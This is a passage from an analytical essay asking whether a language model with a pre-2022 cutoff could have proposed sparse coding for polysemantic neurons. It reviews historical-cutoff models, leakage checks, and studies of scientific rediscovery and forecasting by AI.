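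A model could also have proposed a better design than the one researchers first used. The Conjecture researchers and Anthropic started with ReLU, which is weaker than TopK. TopK did well in both the synthetic test and the one with known features, and it is essentially the sparse autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey described in 2013. Temporal Feature Analysis also draws on older work. Lubana and colleagues cite research from 2002 on extracting slowly changing signals, and a 2007 paper in which Charles Cadieu and Olshausen separated stable from changing parts of a signal.

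The pre-2022 literature also contained grounds for many of the valid reservations about sparse coding. Korznikov and colleagues point out that theorists had shown by 2015 that a learned dictionary can reconstruct data well without matching the true one. Heap and colleagues cite a 2020 paper for the idea of testing an interpretability method on a random network. A model that proposed sparse coding in 2021, warned that the dictionary might not be unique, and recommended a random network as a control would have anticipated much of the later criticism. A test that checks only whether the model proposed the method would score it no higher than a model that gave just the method's name.

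If a model's answer from 2021 is scored by whether the method works, its score could change each year as opinions about the method shift. Makelov and colleagues reached different conclusions about sparse autoencoders in 2024 and 2025, and DeepMind's team first made them a main goal and later lowered their priority. What researchers proposed in 2022 is a matter of record, so it makes sense to score the match with history separately from the quality of the advice.

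## Experiments with models trained only on older text

The most direct way to find out what a model would have proposed before a given date is to train one only on text from before that date. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could come up with general relativity. The Asia Business Daily reports that he offered this "Einstein Test" as an indicator of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The idea predates the summit, as *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 article in *TIME* for it.

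Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1911 doesn't reliably remove what it learned later, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), especially when that knowledge has only a causal connection to the question. For example, the model could avoid mentioning general relativity and still steer towards curved space. Several people have therefore trained models from scratch on old text, although this costs more.

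### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to running Hassabis's test. For his project, Machina Mirabilis, he trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Because his cutoff is earlier than the 1911 cutoff in Hassabis's test, he hoped the model would arrive at quantum mechanics and special relativity as well as general relativity.

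Hla describes one version in a model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. After the general training, he trained the model on more physics texts and then on examples of how to respond to physics questions. Finally, he used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train it on observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Whether this happens depends on the light's colour and not its brightness, which is hard to explain if light is simply a wave. The model had to reason about why its physics failed to account for such results.

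This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation. The card doesn't explain the scale, and it recommends a later version as the best. Hla also kept the training checkpoint with the highest score, so 0.58 probably overstates the model's ability slightly.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on coverage in *Nature*, reports that when Hla gave the model the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a passenger can't tell gravity from acceleration. This was a large hint, because it was an important step towards general relativity. Even so, the model failed most of the time, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without following how the phenomena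 were related.

A success would have been hard to interpret anyway. Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from responses that modern language models had written freely. The reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because anyone who rewards good reasoning about the photoelectric effect presumably knows Einstein's explanation, and the rewards could push the model towards light quanta even if its training text never mentions them.

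### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a much larger model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

Talkie's developers suggest testing whether the model can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They report no results for this, but they did run a smaller test of whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could write Python programs. The model saw several example functions and had 100 attempts at each problem.

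The model solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. The change is very small, but the model did adapt a method it had only just been given.

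Keeping later text out of the corpus was difficult. An old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes, and a modern document may carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise anachronistic documents and removed those it flagged, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model also contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

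The newest software for turning scanned pages into text is more accurate than older programs, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software makes so many mistakes that models trained on its raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised their efficiency to 70%.

Levine and colleagues then trained talkie to hold a conversation. They took questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge talkie's responses during training. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles".

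### Checking 2,344 events for leaks

In May 2026, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues proposed a formal version of Hassabis's test in *The Einstein Test*, with an expert committee to choose the breakthrough and a dataset of everything known before it. They call preparing this dataset "obviously nontrivial", and Luo and colleagues have shown in some detail how hard it is.

TypewriterLM, the model built by Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its 54 billion tokens come mostly from books in Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues wanted to build a capable model that stayed within its cutoff, and didn't ask it to discover anything. They were stricter than Hla or Levine and colleagues about the later stages of training. Each answer that TypewriterLM learned from could contain only words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as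 "the". Modern models helped write and select the training examples, but couldn't add new vocabulary to the answers.

To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how much each event surprised the model. If the model gives a description the probability *p*, and the description takes up *B* bytes of text, its surprise is

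−log₂(p) / B.

A less probable description gets a higher surprise score, and dividing by length keeps long descriptions from scoring higher just for being long. TypewriterLM's scores were higher on average for events after its cutoff, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed no such rise. A few leaks may not change an average much, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events, which they chose because a current Gemini model could identify and date them.

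Under the stricter of two marking schemes, an answer had to include the right year and something correct that wasn't already in the question. TypewriterLM managed this for one of the 1,168 events after 1913 (0.1%). Under the looser scheme, which didn't require the year, the figure was 0.6%. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the same fault in the library's records. For journals and other series, the recorded date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be recorded as a work from before 1913.

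These rates are only weak evidence against leakage, because TypewriterLM recalled just 6.2% of the events from before its cutoff under the strict scheme. If it recalls leaked events about as often, one success suggests that around 16 of the later events were in its corpus. This crude estimate may well be too low, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an event from before the cutoff. talkie recalled 34.5% of earlier events and, after rounding, 0.0% of later ones, even though its developers knew that it had learned about the United Nations. A test on famous events also can't show whether a particular scientific paper has leaked into the corpus.

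### Can a small model discover zero?

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) avoided most of these problems by choosing a much simpler discovery and generating the data themselves. They trained small networks on sums with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, and left out every sum with zero as one of those numbers. They then tested the networks on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

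During training, the networks saw the symbol "0" only as the last digit of answers like 10. The largest had 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Zeng and colleagues first trained some of the networks on ordinary English, with mathematical symbols removed and nearly all numerals converted into words. They wanted to know whether language would help, as some psychologists believe it helps children learn about numbers.

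None of the networks learned to handle zero, with or without English. Two larger models, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, each with about a billion parameters, also failed. Their original training had already included zero, so Zeng and colleagues replaced all the digits with unfamiliar symbols.

A few examples containing zero made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training sums contained zero, the network already trained on English got more than 60% of the test sums right. With 1,024, it got more than 90% right. A network not trained on English needed about twice as many of these examples to do equally well.

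The complete failure without examples may be partly due to the training. None of the 10,000 answers in the training set began with "0", which gave the network strong evidence that no answer would. A mathematician who has never considered the possibility is in a different position. Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn, and found that the networks did best with those in the middle of the range and had trouble with nine as well as zero. They suggest that a network can infer how a missing digit behaves from its neighbours on both sides, and zero and nine have fewer neighbours.

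### Hard ideas and weak models

Suppose an early-cutoff model fails to produce an idea. The idea may have been out of reach from the literature of the time, or the model may have been too weak to reach it. This is the main difficulty in interpreting all of these experiments. Luo and colleagues tested several models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, with these results:

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
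|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2017 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-1900 did no better on the harder ones. Hla was asking a model that couldn't reliably do school science to come up with general relativity, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether a capable reader could have reached the theory from the physics of 1900. talkie, the strongest of the historical models, performs about as well as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 with about an eighth as many parameters.

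The comparison is a little unfair to the models trained on older text because the questions are in modern English. On a separate test of common sense, Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions in the style of the 1800s, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Unfamiliar language therefore explains some of the gap, but the modern model still scored 14 points higher.

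Levine and colleagues separated the two explanations more carefully by building a "modern twin" for talkie. The twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computing power, but on recent web pages. It did better than talkie on average, but removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the difference. The two models were similar at understanding language and working with numbers. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the different mix of subjects account for much of the remaining difference.

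A twin like this would be a useful control in a discovery test. If the twin had been trained on text about relativity and still couldn't follow Einstein's reasoning, talkie's failure to invent relativity would be very weak evidence of how hard the invention was. Levine and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

Failure on a historical test is informative only if the model has shown that it can do comparable work when the answer isn't new. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that either result would be valuable, and that failure under controlled conditions would teach us "something profound" about AI and physics, which is too generous for the models built so far. The problem doesn't apply to successes in the same way. If GPT-1900 had produced general relativity without any leaks, its weakness as a model would have made the result more impressive.

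The historical models will probably improve. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### From relativity to a borrowed method

If a strong model failed to find general relativity, that wouldn't show it would also miss sparse coding. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, divides Einstein's achievement into formulating new premises and working out what follows from them. He thinks a language model could plausibly work out the consequences but lacks the means to formulate the premises, because Einstein had very little data to generalise from and premises can't be deduced.

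The Decoder reports that Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the most plausible explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. By 2022 sparse coding had a name, several algorithms and a large literature, so choosing it was more like the doctor's task. Even if Zahavy is right about relativity, a model could still have recommended sparse coding.

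The comparison makes the task sound slightly too easy, though, because a doctor starts with a patient who has symptoms of something on the list, while a model told only about polysemantic neurons would first have to identify superposition as the underlying problem. An experiment on planetary motion suggests how a model might fall short at this stage. 张 reports that in July 2026 the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them but missed their common structure, and it came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. That is discouraging, but the model was inferring a law from orbits, whereas a model in the retrodiction test could draw on what it had read.

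The zero experiment resembles borrowing an idea from another field more closely than its title suggests. Because Zeng and colleagues turned numerals into words, the networks that read English had presumably come across "zero" and "nothing" many times. They had the concept in English but didn't apply it to sums, where almost nothing connected the word with the symbol. Once they had some examples connecting the two, the English seemed to help. A model from 2021 would be somewhat better off, since it would have read about sparse coding for photographs and word embeddings, where the mathematics closely resembles that for neurons. But the examples that helped in the zero experiment were sums just like the ones in the test, so we can't infer that examples in one field would be enough to prompt the same idea in another.

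talkie's decoder is an actual case of borrowing, but an extremely easy one, because the method was in the prompt and needed a change of one character. At the other extreme, 张 mentions an AI system that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance and noted that the system had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. That's much nearer to what the sparse coding case requires, but it involved a current system with no early cutoff.

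### Models with a cutoff before 2022

Plenty of text from 2021 is already digital, so a model with a 2021 cutoff can be built without scanning old books, and some suitable models already exist. The important date is March 2021, when Yun and colleagues released their paper on BERT, because a model trained on that paper could simply reproduce its method.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Earlier than the BERT paper? |
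|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2017 | 1.55 billion | Yes |
| Pythia | 2020 | up to 12 billion | Yes |
| Models with yearly cutoffs, 2020 version | 2020 | up to 4 billion | Yes |
| Models with yearly cutoffs, 2021 version | 2021 | up to 4 billion | No |
| First GPT-4 | about September 2021 | undisclosed | No |

GPT-2 XL comes well before the 2022 cutoff and also predates *Zoom In*. But its training text came from web pages linked to on Reddit by the end of 2017, which would not include most of the literature on sparse coding.

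The Pythia models are more promising. They were released in 2023 but trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes many scientific papers. The paper describing the Pile dates from 2020, so the original collection can't contain a paper from March 2021. However, the Pythia models have limited ability. The one-billion-parameter version is one of the models that couldn't discover zero, and even the largest is small by current standards.

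Researchers in finance have built models with a new cutoff every year, because a model trained on text that reveals later share prices is useless for testing forecasts of them. Luo and colleagues mention three such families with cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, including the ChronoGPT series. An examiner could put the same question to the 2020 and 2021 versions and see whether the extra year of text made a difference. But the largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters, and they were trained on only about 100 billion tokens per year.

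The first GPT-4 is far more capable than anything else in the table. People usually give September 2021 as the end of its training data, which is before *Toy Models of Superposition* but about six months after the BERT paper. OpenAI then trained it further on conversations and feedback before releasing it in March 2023, and some of that material could have been more recent. Luo and colleagues also cite research showing that the cutoffs developers report for modern models often differ from the dates the models' knowledge reflects, and an error of a few months would matter here.

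The one model whose failure would be fairly informative may have had the answer in its training data, and the models trained on text too old to contain the answer may be too weak to find it. Training a large model with current methods on text from 2020 or earlier could avoid this problem. The text exists, so the main obstacle would be the cost. Its developers would still have to teach it to answer questions without using newer models as judges. talkie learned to write listicles from its judge, and a judge from 2026 could pass on the idea of sparse autoencoders in the same way.

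## Tests of whether current models can rediscover published ideas

Most models trained only on old text are too weak for us to learn much from their failures. Researchers can instead test a capable current model on papers published after its training data ended, which are plentiful and already digital. But this limits which ideas they can test. Every capable current model's training data covers sparse autoencoders, so these experiments can't show what an equally capable model would have said about polysemantic neurons in 2021, but they can show which parts of a similar task models do well.

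To propose sparse coding for polysemantic neurons, a model would have to find the method among the thousands in its training data, recognise that it fits the problem, and write a proposal specifying what to learn and from which data. Experimenters usually do some of this work for the model, for instance by putting the right method in a short list. A high score is then not evidence that the model could have done that part itself.

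### Fifty-one chemistry papers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MOOSE-Chem*, assumed that most hypotheses in chemistry combine a research background with one to three inspirations, meaning pieces of knowledge that nobody had connected with that background. They illustrate the idea with an example from machine learning. The background is a network made of several layers of logistic regression, the inspiration is the chain rule from calculus, and the hypothesis is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. When a hypothesis h needs a single inspiration i from a literature I, the chance of getting there from the background b is roughly

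P(h | b) ≈ P(i | b, I) × P(h | b, i).

The first factor is the chance of finding the inspiration, and the second is the chance of composing the hypothesis from it. Each further inspiration adds another pair of factors.

Chemistry PhD students divided 51 papers in this way, 47 of them from *Nature*, *Science* or a *Nature* sub-journal. None of the papers was online before 2024, and the training data of the main model, GPT-4o, ended in October 2023. The students checked that the backgrounds contained nothing from the inspirations or hypotheses. They also wrote stricter versions of the backgrounds, because a well-chosen question can make its answer easier to guess.

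To test finding, Yang and colleagues mixed about 120 papers that had served as inspirations with highly cited chemistry papers from *Nature*. GPT-4o read the titles and abstracts 15 at a time and picked the three in each batch that seemed most likely to help with the question. Each further round of picking cut the pool to about a fifth. The results for the largest pool, of 3,000 papers, were:

| Share of pool kept | Papers kept, roughly | True inspirations still in the pool |
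|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 95.8% |
| 4% | 120 | 86.9% |
| 0.8% | 24 | 70.6% |
| 0.16% | 5 | 52.0% |

The last row is the most impressive, because five papers picked at random would almost never include a true inspiration. The 4% result is easier to achieve than it looks, because the pool held about 120 inspirations across the 51 questions, and the rest were famous papers chosen at random. If GPT-4o could tell the two groups apart, perhaps because the inspirations were more specialised, it could score well by keeping those 120 papers without considering the question.

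Yang and colleagues suggest that language models may already contain links between pieces of knowledge that no scientist has connected. The hit rates are compatible with that, but GPT-4o only had to select an inspiration when it appeared in a batch of papers, not come up with one. It also had to select three papers every time, so the test didn't measure whether it could recognize that none of them would help.

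Smaller models could also do part of this task. When cutting a pool of 300 papers to 4%, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 kept 43.5% of the inspirations, the 70-billion version kept 83.0%, and GPT-4o kept 83.7%. The largest Llama did slightly worse than the 70-billion version. These results are mildly encouraging for models with an early cutoff, most of which have only a few billion parameters, provided someone gives them a list of papers.

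Composing was harder. In one experiment Yang and colleagues gave their system, which consists of a series of prompts to GPT-4o, only the true inspirations. It tried several ways of combining each one with the background, criticised and revised the results, and merged the best parts. In another experiment, the system had to choose its own inspirations from 300 papers, of which it kept 4%. Chemists then compared its best hypotheses with the published ones:

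| Expert score | Meaning | Inspirations supplied | Inspirations retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Three or all key points, no obvious flaws in the additions | 9 papers | 0 papers |
| 4 | Three or all key points, flawed additions | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | Two key points | 22 | 19 |
| 2 | One key point | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | A key point, but in a different role | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | No key point | 0 | 6 |

The system reproduced the main points of 21 papers when it was given the inspirations, but of only two when it had to retrieve them. Retrieval at this setting kept a dozen papers, including about 84% of the true inspirations, so missing inspirations can't explain the whole drop. The system mostly built its hypotheses from the other papers. In a run with a pool of the same size, 64% of the 7,659 hypotheses used none of the true inspirations, and only 4% used two.

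GPT-4o was also poor at identifying which of the generated hypotheses were closest to the published ones. It scored every hypothesis for validity, novelty, significance and potential, and Yang and colleagues ranked them by these scores. On a scale from 0 (top of the ranking) to 1 (bottom), the hypotheses closest to the published ones averaged 0.49, and those that used no true inspiration averaged 0.50. They point out that some hypotheses in the second group may be good ideas in their own right. That's fair, but the ranking would have given a chemist little help in choosing among about 150 hypotheses per question.

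The expert scores are also somewhat inflated, because the chemists saw only two or four hypotheses per paper, which GPT-4o had selected by comparing them with the real answer. GPT-4o's own scores were higher than the chemists'. When the system was given the inspirations, GPT-4o gave full marks to the best hypothesis for 28 of the 51 papers, and the chemists did so for nine.

### From two parent papers to a third

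In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model summaries of two papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that had built on both, so the model did not have to find the two papers itself. Their example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which combined deep neural networks with learning through self-play.

The dataset has more than 17,000 examples from eight fields, including computer science, physics and economics. Each example starts from a paper that combined ideas from two papers it cited. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the two cited papers and explained the combination. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote the explanation without mentioning the citing paper, and this became the correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro also scored the models' attempts from 1 to 10 for similarity to that answer. On 60 attempts, its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of two PhD students'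 scores.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75. Under the marking scheme, that score means an answer is on the right topic but misses the main contribution or its technical detail. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about the same. Even when given both parent papers, these models seldom produced the researchers' insight.

Training on the task helped considerably. He-Yueya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-4B for insights that resembled the real ones, using only papers about language from before July 2023. The trained model scored 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro on later papers from all eight fields, and 34% higher on papers whose parents had not appeared in this training. He-Yueya and colleagues conclude that the course of scientific ideas is partly predictable.

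The model may also have learned the style of the correct answers, since the same two Gemini models produced them all. Two PhD students compared its insights with those of the original Qwen3-4B and judged the trained model's closer to the real insight in about 90% of cases. This suggests the improvement wasn't just a quirk of the automatic marker, but the comparison covered only 30 pairs, and a similar style can sway people too.

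Leakage is harder to rule out because the July 2023 limit applies only to the extra training. Qwen3-4B's original training data runs to 2025 and could include many of the test papers. The model's low scores before the extra training suggest that it rarely recalled them, but the extra training might have made it better at using what it had memorized.

This task barely tests whether a model can recognize which papers belong together, because every pair of parent papers it receives does. In one demonstration, He-Yueya and colleagues combined a paper on very deep networks for reinforcement learning with one that uses superposition to explain why larger language models perform better. The trained model suggested that deeper networks might store states, actions and goals in superposition. This may be a good idea, but a model told to combine two papers will do so whether or not the combination is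 worth making.

### Forecasting 4,760 advances

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, used a language model to write questions about 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, taken mainly from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and widely read papers on AI. The model worked from the papers' abstracts and left out any new names that would identify the answer. A single advance could lead to a yes-or-no question about whether it would happen by a certain date, a choice between four approaches, a request for a method, and a question about when the advance would appear.

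One advance was the discovery of two drugs that make the opioid receptor's partner protein release a molecule called GTP more readily than bind it. In mice, low doses of such a drug strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. Asked to choose between four approaches, GPT-5.4 picked drugs that activate the receptor only partially, on the grounds that the evidence up to 2025 favoured them. The request for a method was open-ended, but it already mentioned that GTP and its counterpart GDP are exchanged in both directions, and noticing that this mattered was a large part of the discovery.

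GPT-5.4 did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 79% correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%, GPT-4o 53%, and Llama 3.3, the weakest of the six models, 43%. Guessing would give 25%. Each question lists the right method alongside three alternatives, so a model only has to recognise it. The average score on AI papers was 53%, lower than on biology or neuroscience papers.

The open-ended requests give the model a problem but no method, so it has to both find the ideas it needs and combine them. A language model scored the answers out of 10 for alignment, specificity, novelty and feasibility. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but alignment rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models write more detailed and original proposals without getting much closer to what researchers go on to do. That would fit the chemistry results, but it depends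 on what the alignment score measures. Wu and colleagues define alignment as whether the proposal addresses the stated problem, but they treat it as closeness to the real paper's method when they discuss their results.

All six models scored between 45% and 53% on the yes-or-no questions, about what guessing would score. This seems to be weaker evidence against the models than Wu and colleagues suggest. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the opioid finding because such a specific result seemed unlikely to appear by the deadline. That is a sensible answer to almost any narrow prediction, but the original questions all describe things that happened, and the altered versions, whose correct answer is "no", are often just as narrow.

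When people and GPT-4o had the same background material, people scored 67% on multiple-choice questions about AI and GPT-4o scored 40%. But the participants answered after many of the advances in the questions had appeared. They skipped any they recognised, but could still have known in general which ideas had become popular. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models in the study.

Wu and colleagues checked the open-ended answers for leakage. Before scoring each one, the judge searched the web to see whether it contained terms, methods, datasets or discoveries that were unavailable before the model's cutoff. If it did, the answer earned no credit. The rule catches answers that use the name a later paper gave to its method. But it could also penalize a model that worked out the new method for itself, because the judge could mistake that success for a leak. This is less of a problem when the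 target is an old method in a new role, as with sparse coding, because only the later vocabulary would suggest a leak.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much leakage matters. For four of the models, some of the advances appeared before the training data ended. Multiple-choice accuracy was only 3 to 6 percentage points higher on those than on later advances, and open-ended scores differed by less than 0.1 out of 10. Either the models had not absorbed most of these papers, or they failed to connect them with questions that left out the new names. Training on one relevant paper, such as the 2021 paper that used a sparse dictionary on BERT, may therefore help a model less than feared. This inference does not extend to current models, which have seen a whole literature on sparse autoencoders.

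Letting models search for material from before their cutoff helped more consistently, generally improving their results on a sample of 500 advances. Some of that material was presumably in their training data already. A model trained on the sparse coding literature might likewise fail to use it until someone gave it a relevant paper.

### Recall and judgement

The experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, in which disguising the names made a model much worse at choosing between rival explanations, tested recognition alone. The experimenters supplied both explanations, so the model had nothing to find or compose. They also tried a disguised version that withheld the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would give 50% throughout, and the results for individual episodes were:

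| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Withholding the statistics made little difference to the model's performance. If it had been reasoning from the evidence, it should have done worse without the statistics. This supports the experimenters' view that the model was mostly recalling.

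The model still got relativity right in the disguised trials because the experimenters had renamed the symbols but kept the formula, and (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever letter stands for speed. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 disguised trials, or 35%. On the constructed episodes it was right in 6 of 24, so it seems to have favoured the wrong explanation instead of guessing.

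Recall may not be the only reason for the fall. The experimenters note that renaming things can change a model's accuracy even on primary-school arithmetic, where there is no famous episode to remember. The 60 trials also covered only five problems, each repeated 12 times, so the effective sample is smaller than 60. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is not a strong one; in Wu and colleagues' study it chose the right approach 47% of the time, far behind GPT-5.4. A stronger model might do better on the disguised problems, either by judging the evidence properly or by recognizing more of the original episodes.

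The relativity result suggests that it is hard to make a current model ignore what it knows. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that telling a model to answer as if it were 1911 is unreliable. Disguising the problem removes the names but can leave a formula that the model recognises. Another approach is unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge. Here, unlearning would have to remove the name of an idea and also weaken the associations that let the model recognise it from its mathematics. For sparse coding, those associations span neuroscience, signal processing and statistics, and an examiner would want to leave most of that knowledge intact.

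### Borrowing from another field

Sparse coding came to interpretability from neuroscience and signal processing, so a close parallel would be a test whose answer lies outside the question's field. The chemistry experiment is a partial parallel. Its inspirations are papers that, as far as the experimenters know, nobody had linked to the question in that way, but they are in a pool of chemistry papers, so the model never has to look outside chemistry.

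Published text can contain such links before anyone notices them. King, describing Swanson's work on fish oil, says they stay hidden because no one can read and integrate all the relevant papers. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which word embeddings trained on 3.3 million materials science abstracts pointed to useful materials years before researchers discovered them. A current language model is trained on far more text. Still, recommending a material for a known purpose is more like finding a method than explaining how to use it.

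He-Yueya and colleagues' model improved in physics and economics after training only on papers about language. The skill that carried over was combining two papers that someone else had chosen. The model didn't borrow between fields, for example by applying a method from language research to physics.

*Null Controls* classifies fourteen automated discovery systems by the kind of step each one performs. None is classified as transfer, which means applying another field's language to a problem. Most are specialised programs, such as AlphaFold and several that fit equations to data, so their absence from this category is weak evidence about what a general language model could do if asked for help.

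The same paper includes an experiment on how to recognise that a borrowed idea fits. The experimenters mapped one simulated physical system onto another and proposed that a conservation law from the first also held in the second. A comparison of the two systems' structure accepted all six genuine cases, but also two of the six in which the experimenters had broken the symmetry behind the law. Checking whether the second system conserved the quantity gave the right answer in all twelve cases. A language model that proposed sparse coding from a written description would be relying on a similar structural resemblance, which is a useful clue but can mislead. It could strengthen the proposal by suggesting an experiment to check it.

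Evidence on how training data affects discovery bears less directly on the question. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) started from a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. Under this rule, if 30% of the items in a sample appear exactly once, the next item has roughly a 30% chance of being new. They reasoned that a model trained on many facts that appear only once should give more probability to things it has not seen, which must include any discovery.

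Researchers trained two open models on sets of materials and varied the share of examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. The models more often produced the exact formula of a material added to the database after their original training when this share was higher. The pattern held when the number of different combinations stayed fixed, and also in a task about editing DNA.

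Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse on materials, and the share of one-off examples no longer mattered. When the training also included materials, more one-off DNA examples generally helped a little. This fits the small-network experiments with zero, where English seemed to help with sums only once the training data included some sums containing zero. In both cases, though, the models were learning to produce new items of a familiar kind. Recommending a known method for an unfamiliar problem is a different task, and a model that does well on the first could still do badly on the second, or the reverse.

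Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory also implies that models produce discoveries and falsehoods together, because both come from outside the training data. If each plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, a model should produce about one falsehood for every discovery. In their experiments on new materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, the two rose together. A test that gives a model many attempts should therefore report incorrect proposals as well as correct ones. A correct proposal among 150 is much less useful to a researcher than one among three, especially if the model can't identify it.

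## How a direct test could be run and scored

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of this exact test. This section proposes a design for one, and most of its parts have precedents.

The closest published experiment also concerns research on neural networks. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) divided the findings of each of three recent conference papers into 10 to 12 smaller ones. They then gave AI systems the papers' research questions, without the findings or web access. Six current AI agents, which could run experiments and read one another's write-ups, recovered 62.7% of the smaller findings on average. Simpler systems recovered 14% to 21%.

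One of the papers appeared in 2025, before the models were released, so it may have been in their training data. The agents recovered 75.8% of its findings, their highest rate for any of the papers, as one would expect from leakage. But simpler systems running on the same models recovered only 6% to 19%, so the findings can't have been easy to recall.

Du and Chung's agents also had networks to experiment on and 300 rounds of work. In a retrodiction test, a model that hasn't read the answer only has to make a proposal.

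### Which cutoff to use

The model's training data has to end before the target appeared. *HindSight* (2026), which matches generated ideas with later papers, divides the literature at June 2023 but uses a model whose training data runs to December 2023. That data could therefore include the first six months of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate, but *HindSight* mistakenly treats this overlap as a safety margin against leakage.

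Three cutoffs make sense for sparse coding:

| Cutoff | What the model could recall | What a correct answer would add |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2021 | Sparse coding for images and word embeddings; the description of polysemantic neurons in *Zoom In* | Applying the method to hidden activations in order to deal with polysemantic neurons |
| End of December 2021 | The same, plus a sparse dictionary for BERT's hidden activations | Seeing that polysemantic neurons pose the same problem |
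| Early September 2022 | The same, plus eight more months of research | The same small step, from roughly the literature that Elhage and colleagues had |

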